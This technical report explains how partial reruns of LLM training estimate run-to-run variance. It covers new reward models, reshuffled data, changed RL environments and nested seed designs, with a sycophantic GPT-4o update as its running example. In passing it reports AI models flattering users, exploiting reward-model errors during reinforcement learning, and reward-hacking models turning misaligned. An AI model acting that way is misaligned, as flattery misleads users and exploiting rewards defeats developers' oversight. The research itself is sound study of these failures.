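# Varying reward models, data order and RL environments instead of repeating a whole training run

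## What does a full rerun repeat, and what do the cheaper substitutes leave fixed?

Developers train a large language model in stages, and chance enters at every stage. A random number generator sets the model's initial parameters, shuffles the training data and samples the responses the model later learns from. Two runs of the same recipe therefore produce somewhat different models, and a behaviour that appears in one may be missing from the other. The direct check is a full rerun, which repeats the whole pipeline, including pretraining, with fresh random choices throughout. Few groups can afford that for a large model, so researchers turn to partial reruns, which repeat only some stages or redraw only some random choices and keep the rest fixed. They can train a new reward model (the model that scores responses during training), feed in the data in a different order, or change the set of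 tasks the model practises on.

A company that has paid for one training run may find that the resulting model flatters its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update within days. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the reward signal that limited flattery. One of the changes added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

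That explanation is plausible, but a single trained model is also consistent with other explanations. Thumbs-up data might push any model toward flattery. The reward model might have picked up a quirk that another one trained on the same ratings would lack. Or the result might be due to chance, and another seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) would have produced a model that flatters less. Testing each explanation means repeating a different part of the pipeline.

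### Stages and random choices

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, explains that each training stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, its saved parameters. Pretraining begins from random parameters and trains the model to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in web text, code and scientific literature. Mid-training continues with the same objective on more carefully curated text, about 1.9 trillion tokens in that report. The seed of a pretraining run usually fixes both the initial parameters and the data order, though *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives each its own seed so that either can be changed alone. The seed can also determine which texts the model sees. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained copies of the language model T5 from five seeds, and each copy saw a different sample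 of the corpus because none got through all of it.

Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate good responses to a range of prompts. It starts from the parameters the previous stage produced, so a fine-tuning seed may control only the order of the examples. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, studies 150 small models and uses the post-training seed to control only this order.

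Developers next train the reward model by collecting judgements about which of two responses is better and fine-tuning a language model to predict them. The resulting reward model varies randomly with the sample of comparisons, the fine-tuning seed and the language model's pretraining seed. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned each of their five pretrained models five times, producing 25 reward models that differed only in their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.

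During reinforcement learning, the language model (the policy) writes responses, and each update shifts it toward those that scored well. The responses are sampled randomly, and chance differences early on can affect later training because each update changes the model that writes the next batch. Recent recipes run several such stages in sequence. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists eight stages after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, three stages of practice with tools, and reinforcement learning from human feedback for qualities that no hard verifier can check.

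Fixing every seed does not remove all randomness. Chang and colleagues started several pretraining runs from one seed with identical code and settings, and the parameters differed after the first step because arithmetic on graphics processors is not fully deterministic. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured the remaining variation in much smaller models by training 200 times with all seeds fixed. They also repeated the search for hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate. This search added about as much variance, on average, as the initial parameters did, and a rerun that keeps the old learning rate does not capture it.

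A new seed can also change less than the user expects. The three seeds in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) changed the initial parameters, but the program never passed the seed to the routine that shuffles the data, so all three runs used the examples in the same order.

### How a reward shapes the policy

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into probabilities of preference. For a prompt x and two responses, it sets

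P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts r to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible. Because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes no prediction, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out. Two equally good reward models can therefore give the same response very different raw scores.

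Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference's, taken over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities. A smaller λ lets the policy move further from the reference.

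The exact solution of this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/λ) and rescales. If flattering answers score one point above plain ones and λ is 0.5, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. A reference policy that flatters 10% of the time ends up flattering 45% of the time, and one that starts at 50% ends at 88%. The reward model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the training that produced the reference policy, which a new reward model would not change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that optimisation increases sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting policy's high-reward responses. In the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), which reward model produced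 the largest true improvement also depended on the starting policy.

Where a program can check the answer, no preference model is necessary. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines the usual verifiable reward for mathematics or code as 1 if the response matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A reinforcement-learning environment extends this to tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer. Each task in *UI-Mate* (2026) specifies a starting state, a finished state and an executable grader that must return 0 on the start and 1 on the finish. Passing that check shows only that the grader agrees with its own reference solution, so the developers test separately whether it matches the instruction. A faulty grader can affect a policy just as a faulty reward model can.

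### What each substitute repeats

When researchers change any ingredient of a training run, they have to repeat the stage that uses it and every later stage. This largely determines how much compute a substitute takes and what researchers can learn from it.

| Procedure | What changes | What stays | What needs training again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | Every random choice | The recipe | Everything |
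| New reward model | The scores | Pretrained model, reference policy | Reward model, policy, any later stages |
| New data order in pretraining | The sequence of texts | The corpus and, with separate seeds, the initial parameters | Pretraining and everything after it |
| New data order in a later stage | The sequence of examples or prompts | All earlier stages | That stage and everything after it |
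| New environment mix | The tasks, their graders or their shares | Pretrained and fine-tuned models | Reinforcement learning on the tasks and any later stages |

Training a new reward model takes little compute compared with training a language model of any size, but researchers can learn little from the reward model alone about what training with it would have produced, because the existing policy learned from the old scores. To find out, they normally have to return to the reference policy and run reinforcement learning again. In a recipe like that of *Rufus-Air*, where human feedback comes last, this means repeating one stage. Changing the tasks in its coding stage would mean repeating that stage and the five after it: instruction following, the three tool-use stages and human feedback. Some pipelines have no reward model to replace, because they use direct preference optimisation (DPO),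 which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. The nearest equivalent is to change the pairs.

Papers do not always make clear how much they repeated. *StudentSim* (2026) reports seeds that retrain "the full pipeline", but this covers only its own two training stages, so it is a partial rerun in this report's terms. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states explicitly that its five reinforcement-learning runs start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design and warns that its statistics "do not quantify full-pipeline seed variation". How well the spread from rerunning one stage estimates the spread from rerunning the whole pipeline is a separate statistical question.

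For the company with the flattering model, the right substitute depends on which training stage introduces the flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy on three benchmarks after every stage of three open pipelines. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. If the company's model resembles these, a new reward model would leave most of the flattery in place, and the company might wrongly conclude that its recipe makes flattery inevitable. This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because all three pipelines used DPO or a related method.

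How much a partial rerun can test also depends on what counts as flattery. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 checkpoints and separated two behaviours. Every pretrained model deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from pretrained models but appeared in every post-trained one. Repeating only the later stages could therefore test the second behaviour reasonably well, but would leave most of the first fixed. A partial rerun looks better suited to OpenAI's case, because the company compared two versions of GPT-4o and each such update involves new post-training.

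Earlier training stages may shape how a behaviour develops, even when it appears late. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained branches of one pretraining run on different final 500 million tokens (about 1% of the total), then gave them identical post-training. The branches' refusal rates were similar after supervised fine-tuning but diverged during the preference stage. A team that held pretraining fixed and checked only the fine-tuned model would have missed this difference.

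### Trying a reward model without training a policy

Best-of-n sampling avoids the new policy run. Researchers sample n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, score them and keep the one with the highest reward. The company could draw sixteen responses to each of a few thousand prompts, rank them with the original reward model and several new ones, and count how often a flattering response ranks first. The same responses can be reused for every reward model, so adding another requires only training it and scoring the responses.

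Best-of-n is a weaker test than reinforcement learning because it stays closer to the reference policy. The KL divergence between the two is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 (in natural logarithms). Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took their policies much further than that, and that outright exploitation of reward errors appeared at those larger divergences. Best-of-n can only pick among responses that the reference policy already writes fairly often. Flattery that appears under one reward model and not under others is a useful warning about that model. But even if best-of-n finds no flattery, reinforcement learning may still find a flattering style that sixteen samples would almost never contain.

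### A fresh draw or a different recipe

Researchers can use any of these substitutes to test whether the same recipe gives the same result again, or whether the result still holds after a reasonable change to the recipe. For the first test, they make a fresh random draw, such as training a second reward model on the same comparisons with a new seed, reshuffling the data, or resampling environment tasks from the same families. For the second, they change the design, for example by training the reward model on another group's judgements, sorting the data from easy to hard, or dropping a task family.

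Repeating a run with a new seed provides a baseline for judging the effects of other changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges that its project had been comparing recipes as if running one of them twice would give the same score, and describes the spread across seeds as the null for judging every effect. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeats its training with three seeds and separately varies the prompt templates, corpus composition, fine-tuning method and starting checkpoint.

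A finding can hold across seeds but change with the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to summarise text, using reward models that differed in their pretraining seed. With rewards for summary quality, every reward model made the summaries longer. With rewards for factual accuracy, every one made them shorter. Repeating only the first experiment would have suggested that reinforcement learning lengthens summaries, however many new seeds were used. The two experiments also used different source texts, so the reward was not the only change. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison, in which models learned to write code under three rules for which tests the grader kept. Stricter filtering of the tests led to more programs that exceeded their resource limits, and this result held across three seeds per rule.

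The opposite pattern also occurs. Chang and colleagues compared which prompts their models refused, using a correlation that corrects for sampling noise. On one set of prompts, models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.82 even after training on different safety data, while models with the same safety data but different pretraining seeds correlated at 0.77. Changing the safety data therefore affected the pattern of refusals slightly less than changing the pretraining seed. On a second set, the order reversed, with correlations of 0.39 across safety data and 0.85 across pretraining seeds. The researchers split the prompts this way after seeing the results. They suggest that the second set differed because the safety data they removed had included training prompts from the same source.

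## How much can repeating one stage reveal about the whole pipeline?

Suppose the company with the flattering model keeps its pretrained model and repeats post-training five times with new seeds, and the resulting policies flatter users in 28% to 35% of test conversations. Because all five policies started from the same pretrained model, we can't conclude that the whole recipe produces flattery about 30% of the time. Another pretraining run might have led to policies that flatter in 20% or 40% of conversations, and we can't tell from the five repeats how likely that is.

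### Averages from one pretrained model

The score of a single run can be written as

μ + a + b.

μ is the average score the recipe would give over infinitely many full reruns. The shift a comes from the upstream draw, meaning all the random choices made before the repeated stage, and b comes from the random choices within that stage. Their variances, σ_A² and σ_B², are the variance components of the score. A full rerun redraws both a and b, so the score's variance across full reruns is σ_A² + σ_B², while a partial rerun redraws only b.

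The average of k partial reruns therefore has variance

σ_A² + σ_B²/k.

More repeats shrink only the second term. The variance between the repeats estimates σ_B² alone, because a shifts them all by the same amount. A researcher who divides the repeats' standard deviation by √k to get a standard error leaves out σ_A².

Suppose σ_A is 4 percentage points, σ_B is 3 and k is 5. The variance of the average is 16 + 9/5 = 17.8, so the true standard error is 4.22 points. A single run has a standard error of 5, so the four extra repeats reduce it by less than a point, and no number of further repeats would bring it below 4. The apparent standard error is 3/√5, or 1.34, which makes the estimate look about three times as precise as it is. Five full reruns would have a standard error of √(25/5) = 2.24.

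*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) ran each experiment once and used partial reruns to indicate how much the results might vary. The researchers took a model with 1.6 billion parameters that was 90% of the way through pretraining and finished pretraining it three times on different data. The average benchmark score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. But the three runs shared their initial parameters and first 144 billion tokens, so this figure covers only variation from the last tenth of pretraining. The spread between independent runs could be much larger.

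Partial reruns are more decisive when the spread is large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* repeated one fine-tuning stage on a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap of 7.7 points was bigger than any effect the paper had measured from changing the data or the recipe. That was enough to conclude that those effects might be noise without repeating pretraining, since adding another source of randomness would hardly have made them more certain. How noisy a stage is can also depend on the measure, as the same three seeds made no difference to how consistently the model reasoned in Greek, which was the purpose of the fine-tuning.

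### What a hundred repeats were worth

Bouthillier and colleagues give a formula for the same variance in terms of correlation. If k runs have some random choices in common, their average has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρV,

where V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between any two of the runs. To see that this is the same result, set V = σ_A² + σ_B² and ρ = σ_A²/V. The first term becomes (σ_A² + σ_B²)/k and the second becomes (k − 1)σ_A²/k, which add up to σ_A² + σ_B²/k. In the example, V is 25 and ρ is 0.64, giving 5 + 12.8 = 17.8 as before.

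The paper defines V as the variance given the fixed choices, but the formula works only if V is the total variance, including variation across other draws of the fixed part. Once the upstream draw is fixed, the repeats are independent and their correlation is zero. They are correlated only when the upstream draw is treated as random, as it is when the question is about the recipe in general.

Dividing V by this variance shows how many full reruns the k repeats are worth:

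k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.64, five repeats are worth 1.4 full reruns. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 1.6.

Bouthillier and colleagues ran experiments on five tasks: classifying images, segmenting images, two language tasks using the early language model BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source of randomness in training, they varied the seed 200 times while holding the other sources fixed. Resampling the training data caused the most variance. Varying the initial parameters generally caused less than half as much, about the same as varying the order of the examples.

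The researchers then tested how well repeats that use less compute could replace ideal ones. An ideal repeat redraws every source of variation and searches for new hyperparameters each time. The lower-compute version searches once and reuses the settings. When these repeats varied only the initial parameters, which was the usual practice, 100 of them were equivalent to at most about two ideal ones. Varying only the data sample raised this to between two and ten. Varying every source of variation except the hyperparameter search raised it to between two and 100, depending on the task.

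A hundred ideal repeats took 1,070 hours and a hundred partial ones took 21, which gives the paper's 51-fold reduction in time. But this ratio compares equal numbers of runs, which were not always equally informative. Two ideal repeats also take about 21 hours, at 10.7 hours each. If run times were similar across tasks, partial repeats saved no time on the task where 100 of them were only as informative as two ideal ones. The full reduction applies only where ρ is close to zero.

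The researchers used small supervised models and did not vary pretraining, so their results are weak evidence of how much a new pretraining run would change a language model. The algebra still applies, as does the advice to vary as many sources of randomness as the budget allows. If the company wants to estimate its recipe's average flattery rate, it should redraw the preference sample, the reward model's seed and the order of the prompts together in each repeat of post-training. Varying them one at a time is better for finding out which matters.

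### Nested seeds

Estimating σ_A² takes at least two runs of the upstream stage, and preferably many more. In a nested design, researchers pretrain several models and repeat the later stage k times from each. The variance within each group of repeats estimates σ_B². The variance between the groups' averages estimates σ_A² + σ_B²/k, so subtracting the estimate of σ_B²/k gives an estimate of σ_A².

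In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 copies of BERT that differ in their initial parameters and the order of their training data. For their main case study, they trained five systems from each copy to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured gender bias as the correlation between each system's treatment of 60 occupations and the real share of women in those jobs. Accuracy hardly varied from copy to copy, at about 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

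Some of that range came from the later training. To find out how much, the researchers averaged the five systems from each pretrained model, and the spread between these averages was 0.11. They then averaged random groups of five systems, ignoring which pretrained model each came from. If pretraining made no difference, these averages should have varied just as much, but their spread was only 0.05, which is about a fifth of the variance. The researchers also trained 25 more systems from each of five pretrained models. Four of the five now looked more alike than before, while one still differed from the rest. Several of the apparent differences between pretraining seeds had therefore been noise from the later stage, and at least one was real.

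How much the pretraining seed matters also depends on the test. On most ordinary language tasks, agreement between two fine-tuned models was 1 to 2 percentage points lower when they came from different pretraining seeds than when they came from the same one. On sentence pairs designed to defeat a common shortcut, different pretraining seeds lowered agreement from 88% to 82%, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points across seeds. A stable benchmark score therefore does not show that the pretraining seed is unimportant for unusual behaviour that the benchmark does not measure.

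*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an earlier nested experiment, which pretrained a larger BERT (340 million parameters) with five seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times. It reports F statistics, which compare the variation between pretraining seeds with the variation among fine-tuning runs that share a seed. With 20 runs per pretraining seed, the share of variance due to pretraining is roughly (F − 1)/(F − 1 + 20). The table gives the results and those of a much larger experiment from 2026.

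| Experiment | Measure | Pretraining seeds × later runs | Share of variance from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Underspecification Presents Challenges* | Accuracy, sentence similarity | 5 × 20 | 19% |
| *Underspecification Presents Challenges* | Gender correlation, sentence similarity | 5 × 20 | 30% |
| *Underspecification Presents Challenges* | Accuracy, pronouns | 5 × 20 | 71% |
| *Underspecification Presents Challenges* | Gender correlation, pronouns | 5 × 20 | 26% |
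| Yang and Park | Generalisation to new combinations | 43 × 10 | 74% |

The BERT shares are imprecise because they are based on only five pretraining seeds. A large share of the variance also doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. Pretraining accounts for 71% of the variance in pronoun accuracy, but all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The gender correlation on the same task varied much more, from 0.26 to 0.51.

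The last row comes from *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, in which Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 very small language models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. They fine-tuned the models on a new task using cities either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, then tested them on combinations of the two. The pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the new combinations ranged from 7% to 50%.

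In a random sample of 43 of these models, each fine-tuned ten times, the standard deviation was 3.6 points between pretraining seeds and 2.1 points between fine-tuning runs of the same model. Someone with one pretrained model and ten fine-tuning runs would report a standard error of about 0.7 points for the recipe's average, when the true figure is about 3.7.

Another of their experiments used seven pretrained models chosen to cover the range from poor to excellent, and pretraining accounted for 90% of the variance rather than 74%. Picking extreme cases inflates σ_A², so a team estimating it should choose its upstream draws at random.

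The seven models also differed in how much their scores varied between fine-tuning seeds. Over 14 seeds, the scores of the two worst models varied by 3 and 5 points, while those of three middling models varied by 17 to 21. The spread measured on one pretrained model may therefore be a poor guide even to how much fine-tuning results vary for another. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* calls its spread across initial parameters, with the data order fixed, a lower bound on the full variation between seeds. That is true on average over data orders, but a particular order could give an unusually large spread.

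Nested experiments have become easier to run because some groups have published repeated pretraining runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Yang and Park fine-tuned the ten largest models on invented facts, using the same fine-tuning seed, and tested whether they could combine two facts to answer a question. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 54%. Because each model was fine-tuned only once, this range mixes the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. For larger models, there is evidence that pretraining seeds matter, but no breakdown of the variation by stage. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, although scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, were relatively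 stable.

### Comparisons that start from the same model

Partial reruns do much better at estimating a difference. Suppose the company wants to know whether adding thumbs-up data to the reward signal increases flattery. It trains k policies with the data and k without, all from the same reference policy. If that policy's pretraining happened to make flattery more likely, it did so in both groups, and the shift a cancels out when the company subtracts one group's average flattery from the other's.

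What remains is the possibility that the thumbs-up data has a bigger effect on some pretrained models than on others. If σ_δ is the standard deviation of the treatment effect across upstream draws, the variance of the estimated difference is

σ_δ² + 2σ_B²/k.

The factor of 2 is there because both groups have later-stage noise. With σ_δ = 1 and the earlier values of σ_B = 3 and k = 5, the standard error is √(1 + 3.6) = 2.14 points. The apparent standard error, which leaves out σ_δ, is 1.90, so the company would still be overconfident, but only slightly.

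The next table compares this design with one that trains a single policy of each type from each of five pretrained models. Both designs use ten post-training runs per comparison.

| Design | Average rate | Treatment effect, σ_δ = 1 | Treatment effect, σ_δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretrained model, five later runs per condition | 4.22 | 2.14 | 4.43 |
| Five pretrained models, one later run per condition from each | 2.24 | 1.95 | 2.61 |

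The entries are standard errors in percentage points. Four extra pretraining runs nearly halve the error for the average rate. They reduce the error for a treatment effect by less than a tenth if the effect is similar across pretrained models, and that reduction would rarely justify the cost. If the effect varies across pretrained models as much as the rate does, the cheap design loses its advantage.

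The answer therefore depends on σ_δ, which nobody can estimate from a single upstream draw. Sellam and colleagues' data contain an encouraging case. They continued pretraining each of their 25 models on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped. Bias correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before this treatment and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. Most of the individual models improved, and the average reduction of 0.162 was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Because the two ranges overlap, a comparison of one treated model with an unrelated untreated one could easily have shown more bias in the treated model.

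In a less encouraging experiment, Yang and Park fine-tuned two versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, pretrained with different seeds, using a penalty for moving away from the model's original internal representations. Applying the penalty near the top of the network raised accuracy from 28% to about 40% for one seed, but lowered it from 37% to between 31% and 36% for the other. Each figure averages four fine-tuning runs. A team with only one of these models would have found a fairly consistent effect and could have drawn the opposite conclusion from a team with the other. Yang and Park chose both seeds for their low scores, so the sample isn't random, but the result shows that an effect can change sign with the pretraining seed.

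A treatment effect can also vary between starting models because of the scale researchers use to measure it. The reward in the earlier example, which multiplied the odds of flattery by 7.4, adds 35 percentage points for a policy that starts at 10% but only about 6 for one that starts at 1%. In log odds the effect is the same for both, so σ_δ is zero. If a team has reason to expect a treatment to multiply the odds, it should compare log odds.

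Starting from the same checkpoint removes more noise than using the same seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares three-billion-parameter models trained with and without an initial stage on synthetic data, using three seeds for each approach. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the baseline's score varied by 1.6 points between seeds. The difference between the two approaches still ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across pairs of runs with the same seed. The models in each pair went through all of pretraining separately, so chance differences had time to build up.

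Matched seeds are still worth using, since they require no extra compute. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) uses the same initialisation and data-order seeds for both runs in a pair and treats each pair as a single observation. Repeating the pair with new seeds then captures how the treatment effect varies, which repeating one stage from a single checkpoint does not.

If a team tests several treatments against the same control runs and the control happens to score badly, every treatment looks good. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which tests combinations of design choices in small language models, acknowledges a related problem. Its formula for the standard error assumes that errors are independent, but its configurations use the same streams of data, so their errors may be correlated. Two seeds are too few to estimate the correlation, so the paper reports the results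 for each seed separately.

### Crossed designs and noise from testing

In a nested design, each pretrained model has its own set of later runs. A crossed design combines every setting of one factor with every setting of another, which can show whether the factors interact. Yang and Park took the initial parameters and data orders of ten pretraining runs and trained a model with each of the 100 combinations. A run's original score barely predicted how well its initial parameters would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other initial parameters. Good results seemed to depend on the particular combination, but some of this apparent dependence could be ordinary noise because they trained each combination only once.

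Variances measured one source at a time often don't sum to the total variance because the sources interact, as Bouthillier and colleagues also warn. *The FID Lottery* (2026) studies image generators whose training randomness comes from the initial parameters, the data order and the noise added to images. The variances from changing each source alone add up to about 1.3 times the variance from changing all three together. Varying one source while fixing the others picks up its interactions with them, so the sum counts each interaction more than once. The nested split into σ_A² and σ_B² counts any interaction between the stages only once, as part of σ_B².

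Testing adds its own randomness. The company's flattery rates depend on which conversations it happens to use and on the responses it happens to sample, as well as on how it trained the policies. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated these sources for small reinforcement-learning agents that find objects in a grid world. The experiment used 30 training seeds for each of two architectures, tested every agent on the same maps and repeated each test three times. For one architecture, the average over n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r tests has variance

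σ_seed²/n_s + σ_seed×map²/(n_s n_m) + σ_noise²/(n_s n_m n_r) + σ_map²/n_m.

The final term, which covers maps that are harder for every agent, behaves like the upstream draw. It cancels when both architectures are tested on the same maps, but it matters for claims about how well an agent would do on new maps. Training more agents does not reduce it. The company's test conversations correspond to the maps.

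In that experiment, about ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. A yes-or-no score for whether the agent had learned the task needed about a hundred, because 76% of that score's variation between seeds was noise from testing. A company that labels each policy only "flattering" or "not flattering" would lose information in the same way.

Researchers can remove testing noise from an estimate of training variance. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trains a 50-million-parameter model with five seeds, estimates how much of the spread in loss comes from the limited test sample, and subtracts it. The remaining variation between seeds was up to three times larger with high learning rates or small batches. A variance component taken from a smaller model or a public set of checkpoints is therefore only a rough guide to the variance of another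 training run, even when the architecture is similar.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly separates two kinds of variation within the test itself, variation across questions and variation across sampled answers to the same question. Sampling more answers reduces only the variation across answers. The same separation applies to the difference between two models that answer the same questions.

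Ignoring any one source of random variation can make an uncertain result look firm. Sellam and colleagues compared their models with 25 others that they had pretrained from scratch on the pronoun-swapped text. The new models had a bias correlation of 0.19, against 0.26 for those given the swapped text only at the end. When the analysis allowed for random variation between pretraining seeds but treated the 60 occupations as fixed, the difference looked convincing (p = 0.005). Allowing only for variation between occupations gave p = 0.053, and allowing for both gave p = 0.132.

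The same problem arises in safety research when a few trained models each produce many test responses. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies whether fine-tuning on synthetic documents keeps models that learn to exploit their reward from becoming misaligned in other ways. The error bars in its main results pool scores from the runs in each condition, which the paper notes can understate the variation between runs. Its appendix therefore reduces each reinforcement-learning run to a single score and repeats the comparisons. The main differences remained, with p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with four or five runs per condition.

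## How far do reward models trained on the same preferences disagree?

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons with different seeds may predict held-out human judgements equally well and still disagree about the responses a policy produces during reinforcement learning. The held-out comparisons cover the kinds of response that raters saw, and reinforcement learning will move the policy toward other kinds. If most of the responses that raters liked were both warm and useful, one reward model may have learned to score warmth and the other usefulness. Nobody would notice the difference until a policy began writing warm but useless answers.

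### Equal accuracy, different scores

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models can behave very differently on data from other sources. Details such as the random seed determine which one a team gets, because the models' held-out accuracy is too similar to distinguish them.

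The paper contrasts this with faults that the data make unavoidable. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so the most accurate model had to use them, and retraining with a new seed would have produced the same fault. Retraining a reward model on the same comparisons can likewise expose faults that come from the seed, but not those that come from the comparisons. If the company's users gave a thumbs-up to flattery, every accurate reward model trained on their ratings will reward it.

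Reward models with similar accuracy can still disagree often, partly because noisy human preferences limit how accurate they get. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Reward models trained on data like this often match the human label on about 70% of held-out pairs. Two models with 69% accuracy could disagree on anywhere from 0% of pairs, if they make the same mistakes, to 62%, if their mistakes never overlap. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 43%.

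Eisenstein and colleagues measured the disagreement among 225 T5 reward models. They trained 25 for each combination of three tasks and three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds for each pretraining seed. The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging an assistant's replies, and judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. The models learned the first two tasks from comparisons, which Bai and colleagues had collected for the assistant's replies, and the third from labels on single examples. Within each group of 25, held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

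The researchers then sampled 16 responses to each prompt and checked how often two reward models of the same size scored the same response highest.

| Task | Parameters | Held-out accuracy | Same choice, shared pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
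| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time on both tasks at every size, though they agreed far more often than the roughly 6% expected by chance. Larger models were more accurate, but agreement across pretraining seeds did not rise consistently with size. From the smallest models to the largest, it fell from 45% to 40% on summaries and rose from 41% to 44% on assistant replies. Among models that shared a pretraining seed, the larger ones agreed less often on both tasks.

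### Why new fine-tuning seeds are not enough

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two of the sixteen responses may be about equally good. How highly one reward model scores the response that another picked matters more. For summaries and the largest reward models, a single random response scored 0.67 on average. When a reward model picked the best of 64, its own score for the winner averaged 2.88. Other reward models gave the same winner an average of 2.63 if they shared the first model's pretraining seed, and 2.35 if they didn't. So 11% of the apparent gain over a random response disappeared when only the fine-tuning seed changed, and 24% when the pretraining seed changed too.

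A simple model explains the pattern. Write a response's score as

c + p + f,

where c is common to all 25 reward models, p comes from the pretraining seed and f from the fine-tuning seed. A response can win because c is high or because p and f happen to be high for it, so winners tend to have inflated values of both. A reward model fine-tuned again from the same pretrained model has a new f but the same p, and repeats that part of the error. A reward model with a different pretraining seed has new values of both.

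If the three parts are independent and roughly normal, the share of the gain that disappears equals the redrawn parts' share of the score's variance across responses to one prompt. In the largest models, f then accounts for about 11% of the variance and p for about 13%. In the two smaller sizes, f accounts for 6% to 8% and p for 15% to 19%. A team that changed only the fine-tuning seed would therefore have measured between a quarter and a half of the variance due to seeds. As with other partial reruns, the spread among its reward models would leave out σ_A², which here is the part they inherited from their shared pretrained model. Part of p may reflect the sample of text rather than the initial parameters, since each copy of T5 had seen different text. And c may be wrong, because it includes any error that all 25 reward models share.

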